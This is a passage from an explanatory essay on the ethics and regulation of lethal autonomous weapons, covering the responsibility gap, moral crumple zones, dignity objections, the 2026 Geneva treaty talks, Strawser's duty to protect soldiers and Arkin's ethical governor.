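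Sparrow's 2007 paper offers part of a response. He says that people try to deal with beings that fall between mere tools and full moral agents by stipulating that they are one or the other, and that the case of children shows this isn't always convincing. An army could likewise announce that the commander will lose his promotion whenever the robot kills wrongly, but that wouldn't make him guilty. Smith can reply that he is changing what responsibility means for institutions, much as tax law sets what each person owes regardless of who caused the need for a hospital. His plan is an attractive way to compensate victims and give powerful people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give Sparrow the guilty person he was looking for. Smith also leaves the exact division of penalties open.

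### Could the machine be to blame after all?

Critics have also challenged the sixth premise. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats Sparrow's paper as the fullest version of what it calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Whether a robot can be punished depends largely on what punishment is for. Retraining the robot might prevent another killing, but a grieving relative would probably see that as a repair rather than a punishment.

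*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, by Michael Robillard, rejects as incoherent the middle ground in which a machine makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Robillard argues that either the machine really decides and should answer for what it does, or the decisions belong to the people who made and used it. Sparrow's best defence against this is his example of the child soldier, who seems to make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. But a child can want things and be afraid, and it is unclear whether a targeting program has any comparable inner life.

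### No blame, shared blame and hidden blame

People often say "nobody is responsible" when they mean one of several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the responsibility gap is a set of connected problems, including finding someone culpable and getting officials to account publicly for their decisions. For a soldier at the junction, the most useful distinction is between cases where no one is to blame, cases where many people share the blame, and cases where someone is to blame but nobody can prove it.

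**No one is to blame.** The manufacturer tested the robot thoroughly, officials checked the results, and the commander confined the robot's fire to a stretch of road he had good reason to think was empty of civilians. The man raises his hands while wearing a wet cape that makes his outline look like that of someone aiming a rifle. No reasonable test would have included this situation. Only a case like this is a responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense.

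**Many people share the blame.** The manufacturer used too few pictures of people surrendering, the testers skipped the night trials, and the commander didn't read the warning in the test report. Each could say that the others did worse. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. But they are all still to blame, and an inquiry with enough access could work out what each of them did wrong.

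**Someone is to blame, but nobody can prove it.** For example, an operator sees the raised hands and fires anyway, and then the video disappears. Or the company commander deliberately removes the limits on the robot's targets, but the army classifies the record. The same problem arises in wars fought with rifles. The army can deal with it by keeping secure logs and letting independent investigators see them.

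The law can also fail to punish someone who is plainly to blame, such as the commander in the previous section who knowingly switches on an error-prone robot beside a village. This is a gap in the law, but Sparrow's argument requires the stronger claim that blaming the commander would be unfair.

### Which robots the argument reaches

The argument is weakest for remote-controlled robots, the usual kind in combat so far, because a human decides on every shot. Sparrow himself says that having a human approve every decision to use lethal force avoids the problem in the short to medium term.

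The operator may still have a poor picture and a slow link, like the technician on Earth who steers Matthias's Mars vehicle. But the technician's job is to keep the vehicle moving, whereas the operator of a gun can usually choose not to fire. If he can't tell whether a man is surrendering, he can wait, unless waiting would endanger the squad. He may be blameless if someone jams the link just after he fires and he never sees the raised hands, but that would be an ordinary accident.

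The argument has only a little more force for a semi-autonomous robot, because a human still chooses the target. Sparrow worries that the human may depend on information from a machine. His example is a fighter pilot whose display uses artificial intelligence to mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. If the robot at the junction wrongly labels the three men as armed, the operator's share of the blame depends on whether he had the time and the means to check.

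Supervised autonomy is harder to classify. A human can stop the gun, but if he has only one second to notice that someone is surrendering, he may have control only in theory. Sparrow expected armies to move towards supervised autonomy and then beyond it, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can attack the radio link.

The argument is at its strongest only against fully autonomous robots, and perhaps not against all of them. Sparrow imagines an aircraft that kills prisoners for reasons of its own, which a gun that matches shapes on a thermal image against a fixed list of targets doesn't have. Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons. Simpson and Müller suggest that the important threshold is whether a machine can choose its own goals.

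An autonomous weapon may be fairly predictable if its makers prevent it from learning during a mission, according to *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS. An army could therefore avoid much of Matthias's problem by freezing the software before the robot leaves its base. Frozen software can still make mistakes that its makers can't explain, but they can test the same version the robot will use at the junction.

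### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worries about the opposite outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people blame the human nearest to a machine for a failure that person had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the machine's reputation and its designers.

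One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested to the operators that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they didn't understand. In both cases the humans made mistakes, but the machine's design had helped to make mistakes likely.

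A more recent case shows how hard such blame can be to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does most of a task.

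Suppose the army assigns a private to supervise the robot at the junction. He has a tablet with a stop button, but he is also watching the road and listening to the radio. The robot marks three figures and fires two seconds later. The log shows that a human was supervising and didn't press stop. The manufacturer, the officials who approved the robot and the officer who put it there can all point to that entry, so the private could take the blame for a decision he never really made.

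Sparrow's fear and Elish's can both come true in the same case. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, the dead man's family and the press will still want to blame someone, and the private is the easiest person to identify. So adding a human supervisor doesn't necessarily solve Sparrow's problem. It may only supply someone to punish, unless the supervisor has enough time, clear enough information and the authority to stop the gun.

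A sergeant assigned to the robot is in a similar position. Himmelreich limits his argument to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon. If the sergeant's superiors ordered him to take the robot, he had no such choice, so the argument doesn't make him responsible for the risk it brings. He is still responsible for his own decisions. If he turns the gun towards the house without permission, or leaves the robot running after seeing it shoot a surrendering man, he can't claim to be a crumple zone, blamed for something he couldn't control.

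He would be safer if the army recorded who had chosen the robot's mode, arc of fire and hours of operation, and if he could switch it off without risking punishment. The records would also help investigators examine decisions made further up the chain. Smith describes computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly influence which weapons the military buys. The simulations Smith saw contained no civilians. Nobody would blame the consultants for a death at the junction, although their work may have influenced which kind of robot the sergeant was given.

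## The view that a machine must not decide to kill

Many people think it is wrong to let a machine decide that a human being will die, however well it decides. Suppose an army's robot never mistook a villager for a soldier and recognised every surrender, and a named officer had agreed to answer for each person it killed. That would solve the problem of blame, so Sparrow's 2007 argument would no longer apply, but these people would still object.

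A perfect robot would spare the man with raised hands, so one of his companions at the road junction is a better test of this view. The companion is an armed enemy soldier who hasn't surrendered, and the law of war allows a rifleman to shoot him. Philosophers have offered three arguments that an autonomous gun still must not. They appeal to the soldier's dignity, the respect that enemies owe each other, and the reasons for which people kill.

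### Dignity

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, made the first case in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019). Opponents of these weapons had relied heavily on the claim that software can't tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer thought this risky, because engineers may one day prove it wrong. An argument from dignity would survive any improvement in the software, and it covers soldiers as well as civilians. In outline, it runs as follows:

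1. Every human being, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that forbids others to treat him as a mere object.
2. Killing in war is compatible with that worth only if someone understands that a human life is at stake and decides that taking it is justified.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such understanding. It compares sensor readings with a target profile and fires if they match.
4. An army that lets the weapon choose its victims therefore treats them as objects.

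Ordinary weapons are a problem for the second premise, because a shell can't respect the people it kills. Defenders can reply that a shell doesn't decide anything either, because a gunner or an observer chose the target and could think about who was there. That reply works well for a shell aimed at a trench that someone is watching, but less well for a barrage on a wood where the enemy is probably hiding. The gunners haven't considered any particular man in the wood, yet few people think they have violated the dignity of the soldiers they kill.

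A mine resembles an autonomous gun because it can kill someone nobody has thought about. Defenders of the view that a machine must not decide to kill can accept the comparison and also condemn anti-personnel mines, which most states banned in a 1997 treaty. But states banned them mainly because they kept killing and maiming civilians, which a perfect robot wouldn't do.

Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, surveyed the debate in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She found that "dignity" has several meanings and that autonomous weapons violate it in several ways, but so do other weapons and technologies. She advised opponents to combine dignity with other objections, such as the weapons' effect on international stability.

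The philosopher Leonard Kahn is more critical, in a paper collected in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023). He says those who want a ban on grounds of dignity need to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. Such a property is hard to find, since mines and artillery barrages also kill people whom no human considered individually. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is a machine that chooses its targets, but it needn't kill anyone. A more promising candidate is that the machine chooses a person as its target, but opponents would still have to explain why being killed this way is worse than dying in a barrage.

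Kahn proposes to restrict autonomous weapons instead. By his standard, an attack in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from others, does not target non-combatants and minimizes incidental harm. An autonomous weapon passes if it acts as a responsible combatant would, and Kahn leaves open whether any can. The perfect robot would pass when it shot the companion. An opponent could object that this standard does little more than restate the law of war, and that Kahn has stipulated that the nature of the killer doesn't matter. The objection is fair, but the opponent must then explain what is missing when a machine does exactly what a good soldier would do.

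### Respect between enemies

Sparrow tries to answer this in *Robots and respect* (2016). He builds on Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), which holds that people should direct even deadly hostility at an enemy as a person, because of what he is doing. Shooting a man who is attacking you can meet this condition, but shooting his wife and children to distract him can't. On this account, enemies trying to kill each other still have a minimal relationship as human beings. Sparrow thinks an autonomous weapon may destroy that relationship, because nobody decides to direct hostility at the particular person it attacks. *Robots and respect* also argues, however, that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit.

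Long-range weapons already weaken the relationship, since a missile crew may never see the people they kill. But a missile makes no choices of its own, and Sparrow suggests that a robot's choices can interrupt the link between a human's intention and a death. That would explain why the robot is different. Suppose, though, that the company commander decides that any armed enemy who comes up the road tonight should die. His intention covers the same people for the same reason whether he posts riflemen or the robot, although riflemen carrying out his decision might think about the man before they fire. The robot does weaken the relationship, but it was already weak for soldiers who shell a map reference.

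Sparrow also argues that whether an act shows respect depends partly on convention. An army that fed the enemy's dead to pigs would insult them, although the dead feel nothing, because people understand the act as an insult. Likewise, if people generally regard death by robot as degrading, sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for that person.

This makes the argument depend partly on public revulsion. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022), from the same collection as Kahn's paper, Richard Dean accepts that widespread attitudes give governments some reason to act, but he thinks it is a fairly weak one that more direct concerns about respect for human beings often outweigh. Even if surveys showed that nearly everyone found armed robots repulsive, it would be strange to spare the public's feelings by sending riflemen who would kill more villagers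 than the robots would. Attitudes also change. Many naval officers thought submarines dishonourable before the First World War, and few think so now. Still, people may be reacting to something real that they can't yet explain, which is a reason to investigate their revulsion and look for a better argument.

### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise two objections to letting a machine decide to kill. The first is that no list of rules can capture human moral judgment, so a robot that follows rules can't reproduce it. The second is that even if the robot's choices matched those of the best human soldier, it wouldn't make them for the right reasons.

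Their main example is a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country justly defends itself against an invading army made up mostly of people of that ethnicity. He joins up and kills many of them, always out of hatred, though he kills only lawful targets and never causes excessive harm. Most people think there is something wrong with what he does, even though a decent soldier might have fired the same shots. If so, reasons matter as well as results. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a robot can't act for moral reasons either, so its killings would always be defective in at least one respect.

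Human soldiers often fall short of this standard too. A 19-year-old at the junction may fire at the companion because he heard a noise and panicked. He doesn't weigh the man's life against the military need, and nobody court-martials him if the target was lawful. Defenders of the standard can say that he was capable of doing better, whereas the robot is certain to fail. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described choosing not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell held his fire because he saw a fellow human being, but the shot was lawful, so a robot that fires at every lawful target would have killed the man.

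The example supports the view less than it seems to. Orwell could see the trousers, whereas the operator of a remote-controlled gun, looking at a thermal image from several kilometres away, might see only a warm shape with one arm held low. If war is better when it leaves room for mercy, that is a reason to object to distance and poor cameras as well as to autonomy.

Another reply is that the robot differs from the racist because it has no reasons rather than bad ones. It may be more like a shell, in which case only the commander's reasons matter, and he may have excellent reasons for guarding the road. Defenders can answer that his reasons explain why he switched the robot on but not why it fired at this man, which is the decision he handed over. That is true, but only a very demanding standard would make this fault decisive. The family asleep in the house behind the junction would probably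 prefer an accurate gun with no reasons to a panicking rifleman with human ones, and that preference is compatible with the phrase "defective in one respect".

Ryan Gariepy, a Canadian roboticist, objects less to the machines themselves than to people giving up responsibility for life-and-death decisions, especially around civilians. In an interview with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, he said machines already make some of these decisions in places without civilians. If he is right, this view is largely a version of the worry about blame, and an army that solved that problem would have answered most of it. Rosert, Sauer and Sparrow would say that the man on the road would still be owed something.

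### What the Red Cross and the campaign ask for

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and supporters of a treaty mix moral objections with practical ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps its victims, wants a binding treaty with two tiers. The first would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- unpredictable ones, whose effects users can't adequately foresee or control;
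- those that target people, which the ICRC calls anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The second tier would regulate the rest, for example by limiting where they operate, for how long and against what.

The ICRC sometimes uses strongly moral language, but its detailed case for rules on autonomous weapons is mostly about risk. In August 2026, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, renewed a joint call for rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably won't know who or what their weapon will strike, or when and where. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*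 (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic fight in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and armed groups would get hold of such weapons.

For the second tier, the ICRC wants to allow attacks only on things that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these stay military. If soldiers borrow a bus for a morning, it may be a lawful target until they get off, and a weapon activated earlier could hit it when it is full of civilians again.

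The ICRC's line doesn't quite follow the dignity argument. A tank usually has people inside, and under the ICRC's proposal an autonomous weapon could choose to destroy it and burn them to death. If it is degrading for a machine to decide that a man will die, it seems no less degrading when he is inside a tank. The line makes more sense as a precaution, since software can recognise a tank more reliably than a surrender.

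Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations that has called for binding rules since 2013, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a duty to keep meaningful human control over other autonomous weapons. The campaign shares the concern about blame. Its *Box V* (2026), a statement to the expert talks in March, welcomed draft wording stating that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

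### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" but left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group met for ten days in each of the next three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch.

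At the session of 2–6 March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year, but the chairman, In den Bosch, said this deadline would realistically be missed. He also warned that frustrated states might write a treaty of their own elsewhere.

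The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Several governments made similar complaints at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of wording on reliability, predictability and traceability, and said the report no longer recognised the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Both still wanted to use the report as the basis for a treaty.

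On 29 October the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, to which every UN member belongs, approved a resolution urging negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Such resolutions normally go to the full Assembly for another vote, but neither vote obliges any country to sign a treaty.

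The CCW's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

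Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the compromise gives the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. This is a real but small step, since the old mandate asked only for elements of an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International, who said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

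Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays a report from The Guardian. A country that depends on armed robots evidently need not see such a treaty as a threat to its defence. Ukraine's armed ground robots are also mostly remote-controlled, so the treaty would restrict it less than the word "robot" suggests.

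### Why some states resist

States that resist a treaty don't usually defend killing without human control. At the September United Nations meeting, delegates raised several different objections.

Russia argued that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new bans or limits. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that war does, but offered no evidence for this at the meeting. The law of war does already apply to these weapons, but it is hard to punish anyone under that law when an autonomous robot kills a villager through a fault that nobody intended. Russia didn't say how it would deal with this.

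The United States praised the experts' definition of an autonomous weapon and their wording on human judgment. It said the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and it suggested that states voluntarily share their practices. In early October, it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, according to Excélsior, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted negotiations to take one year. The agreement reached in November set a period of two years and left open whether the outcome would be binding.

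India told the meeting that rules shouldn't obstruct legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and that countries face different threats. China said it supports developing rules and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank Ifri told Excélsior that China's position is deliberately ambiguous, because it favours a binding agreement only once conditions are right.

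Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, made the most practical objection when it said that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the countries best able to build and use these weapons stayed out. Supporters can point to the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which groups of states negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined them, but the treaties changed the behaviour of many armies whose countries did. Recently, though, some European countries have left the mine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, so countries may be more likely to abandon a ban of this kind when their soldiers most want the weapon.

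### What the draft would mean at the road junction

The experts' December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is detailed enough to apply to the robot at the junction, though the September 2026 report dropped or changed parts of it. The draft covers a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under both the draft and the Pentagon's directive, the gun would still count as autonomous if an officer had programmed it beforehand to shoot armed men on this road.

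| Robot at the junction | Covered by the December draft? | Under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | No | Allowed under the ordinary law of war |
| Semi-autonomous, with the operator choosing each target | No | Allowed under the ordinary law of war |
| Autonomous, attacking tanks | Yes | Allowed within limits |
| Autonomous, attacking people | Yes | Banned |

A supervised autonomous robot belongs in the last two rows, since a private who only watches isn't intervening. Because of the word "can", the rules might also cover a robot with an autonomous mode that its owners promise never to use. They would not cover the Droid TW as soldiers normally operate it.

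The GGE on LAWS draft would forbid any use of an autonomous gun in which the army couldn't anticipate and limit the effects as the law of war requires. It also lists measures that states "should" take. Under these, the company commander would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. For example, he might allow the gun to make up to three attacks on armoured vehicles along 200 metres of road between midnight and four. Someone would be able to switch it off in time, or it would have a mechanism that disables or destroys it automatically. The robot couldn't significantly change its own mission by learning on the spot. The army would train its operators, give them controls they can understand and investigate possible violations.

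One of these measures would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would stop the robot from choosing the companion, or anyone else on foot, as a target. But the draft said only that states "should" take the measure, which is weaker than a ban. According to the ICRC, by July the draft no longer included the restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed restoring it and explicitly banning weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact".

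France noted in September that the final report had also left out legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a weapon may alter its own mission. Italy described the agreed standard as human judgment and control that people may exercise "directly or indirectly". An army could claim that a commander who set the robot's limits at dusk was exercising indirect control when it shot the companion at three in the morning. Anyone who believes that a machine must not decide to kill would reject that claim, so the new talks will have to settle what "indirectly" allows.

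## The view that armies owe it to their soldiers to send the robot first

In *Moral Predators* (2010), the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that an army wrongs a soldier by ordering him to risk his life on a justified task that it could do equally well by remote control. His argument starts with the danger to the soldier, while critics of armed robots mostly worry about the people the robots might shoot. Strawser was writing about drones, but the same reasoning covers a tracked robot armed with a machine gun.

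He calls this the *principle of unnecessary risk*. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes it in full. When a commander orders someone to achieve a good goal, he must, other things being equal, choose a means that:

- doesn't violate the demands of justice;
- doesn't make the world worse;
- doesn't expose that person to a potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't.

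The duty to send the robot first covers only justified acts, so a general waging a war of aggression can't use it to justify using robots. It also applies only if the robot can do the job without a "significant loss of capability", and a strong enough moral reason against sending the robot can override it.

Suppose a company commander needs a road junction watched all night while enemy drones circle overhead. If the villagers have left and the task is to stop armed men, a remote-controlled gun may do the job as well as two riflemen in a trench, in which case he should send the gun. If the task is to find out whether a family is still in a house, somebody has to knock on the door. A soldier can do that and the robot can't, so the commander may order him to take the risk.

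1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) notes that Strawser sees drones as part of a "long historical trajectory" of moving soldiers further from their enemies. Olsthoorn finds that most people in the military agree, and quotes the American admiral Gary Roughead, who never wanted to see a sailor or marine "in a fair fight".

### From remote control to autonomy

According to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), Strawser defends only weapons with a human in or on the loop and recommends that Western countries ban fully autonomous ones. He later co-wrote the argument that a robot can't kill for the right reasons. His principle gives him little reason to support taking the pilot out of the decision, because a drone pilot in Nevada is already safe.

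Ground robots complicate this because their operators may be only a few kilometres away, within reach of artillery and drones. If jamming cuts the link to a robot, riflemen may have to take its place. An autonomous robot could therefore protect some soldiers whom a remote-controlled one can't, but its use would still have to meet the other conditions, including that it be just.

The philosopher Erich Riesen tries to extend the principle in Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). He needs three more premises:

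1. Armies should protect their soldiers from unnecessary psychological and moral harm as well as death. By moral harm he means becoming guilty of something terrible.
2. The autonomous weapon obeys the law of war at least as reliably as the average weapon with a human operator.
3. No other feasible method would reduce these risks as much.

Riesen concludes that armies should keep developing autonomous weapons and would have strong reasons to use them if the weapons meet the second premise. He doesn't claim that these reasons outweigh every objection.

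The first premise is plausible. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* reports that Brandon Bryant, who operated the sensors on American drones, described killing as a "soul-crushing experience". *Moral injury* is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. But the paper treats moral injury as a reason to restrain drone attacks, whereas Riesen wants to remove the operator.

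Riesen's point about guilt is weaker. He thinks it is better for many designers, testers and officials to share the guilt for a dead villager than for one young soldier to carry it all, just as it is better for 100 people to feel slight pain than for one to be in agony. But sharing guilt may make each person less careful. Riesen replies that this can't affect how the weapon behaves. It can still affect how thoroughly people test the weapon and where they switch it on. Elish's work on moral crumple zones also suggests that the young soldier might get the blame anyway.

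### Could a robot obey the law better than a soldier?

Riesen's second premise is the hardest to establish. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks robots could do even better than the premise requires. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he predicts that autonomous robots will eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers, though not perfectly. His main concern is civilians, so his argument doesn't depend on Strawser's.

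Arkin's first reason is that a robot needn't protect itself. A frightened rifleman may shoot at a vague shape because waiting could kill him, while an army can accept losing a robot that waits too long. A robot also feels no anger or fear. It could have better sensors than a human, combine information faster, and report soldiers who break the rules. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to ignore facts that don't fit what they expect, and gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

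He supports this with a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, published in 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging their property. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

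These figures are grim, but they cover only human soldiers, not the robots they are being compared with. An armed robot won't kick anyone, but the most important factor at the junction is how often it would shoot the wrong person.

Some of Arkin's reasons support remote control equally well. The operator of a Droid is in no danger from the man on the road and can also wait. Strawser makes this point about drone pilots. Being able to wait is less of an advantage when soldiers are dug in beside the robot, because waiting puts them at risk as well as the robot.

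### The ethical governor

Arkin's proposed safeguard is an *ethical governor*, software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes a shot and the gun itself. The name comes from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. At the junction, it would check a shot as follows:

1. The robot's control software proposes to fire at one of the three men.
2. The governor turns the available information into simple statements, such as "this is a combatant" or "there is a hospital nearby". The robot's certainty about what it has identified, λ, must reach a threshold, τ, that the army set before the mission.
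3. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, taken from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the shot would break even one, the governor blocks it.
4. It then looks for an order that requires the shot, such as "stop armed men from using this road". Without one, the robot holds its fire even if the target is lawful.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for an effective combination that does the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the harm would still be too great for the target's military importance, it blocks the shot.
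6. If every check succeeds, the gun can fire. Otherwise, the operator receives a message explaining which rule prevented it.

Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in a computer simulation of an armed aircraft. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a bombing position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The team made up the figures for each weapon's damage and for how much civilian harm a target could justify.

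The prototype could apply written rules to a simulated battlefield, but its design assumes that the robot can already tell soldiers from civilians. Under its rules, the robot should call friendly troops to take a surrendering man prisoner, but this won't help him if the software mistakes his raised arms for an aimed rifle. Arkin himself lists reliable recognition among the "daunting problems" that remain, along with turning treaties into rules a machine can use. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2010, but better recognition alone wouldn't show that the whole robot behaves better than soldiers on a real road.

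The US Army Research Office funded the work, and Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the system. Arkin's *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014) lists earlier funding from several other parts of the American military. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin found that fellow robot researchers accepted a robot less as control passed from human to machine.

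### Who makes the argument now

Politicians and manufacturers now put the case more simply. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured an enemy position with only ground robots and drones, without using infantry or losing anyone, as Russell reports in *Saving the soldiers*. He also said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Several of the models he named mainly carry supplies or wounded soldiers, so this isn't a count of combat missions.

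Zelensky has good reasons to promote the robots besides concern for his soldiers. Russia has more troops, and robots help Ukraine keep fighting with fewer. Ukraine also hopes to export what it has learned, and Russell notes that Zelensky has discussed long-term agreements with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

Mike LeBlanc, a former US marine who co-founded Foundation, a San Francisco maker of humanoid robots, makes the most explicit moral claim. He told Campbell (2026), in *March of the Machines*, that there is a "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers. According to SAPO, he thinks robots would protect young soldiers and might reduce war crimes committed under extreme stress. His view combines Strawser's argument with Arkin's.

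Levytska (2026) reports in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* that Foundation sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine in February, initially for reconnaissance. They aren't armed for battle, according to Stuff, but the company wants them to eventually be able to use any weapon a human can. Foundation has contracts with the US Department of Defense and would profit if armies accepted LeBlanc's argument.

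An argument can be right even if the person making it has an interest in it. Strawser served eight years in the US Air Force, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, and that service may have biased him or simply taught him what soldiers risk. But the duty he argues for depends on the robot doing the job as well as a soldier, and a manufacturer is a poor judge of that. Whether robots have spared many soldiers has to be judged from the combat record.

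### Passing the danger to civilians

An army can protect its soldiers by putting civilians in more danger, which the sociologist Martin Shaw calls *risk transfer*. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO's air strikes killed about 500 civilians, while NATO lost nobody in combat. Olsthoorn quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook, who observed that NATO would have bombed more precisely if its aircraft had flown lower, where the crews would have been in greater danger. The political philosopher Michael Walzer thinks soldiers must try to prevent civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them, and must accept some extra risk to themselves if necessary.

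Remote control can remove this trade-off. A drone can fly low and slowly without endangering a pilot, which may make civilians safer too. Jeff McMahan argues in his foreword to *Killing by Remote Control* that if Walzer only wants soldiers to take the risks needed to spare civilians, he has no objection to remote-controlled weapons as such. Olsthoorn adds that it would be unsatisfying to put both pilots and villagers in more danger just to prove the pilots' courage.

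On the ground, the trade-off between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians often returns. A soldier near the house may hear a child crying and hold his fire, while an operator looking at a thermal image may never know the child is there. If the commander sends only the robot, he may shift the risk from the soldier to the family. Strawser doesn't permit this, because he thinks an army has no duty to protect its soldiers in ways that would stop them acting justly. The objection is therefore strongest against armies that accept the duty but forget its conditions.

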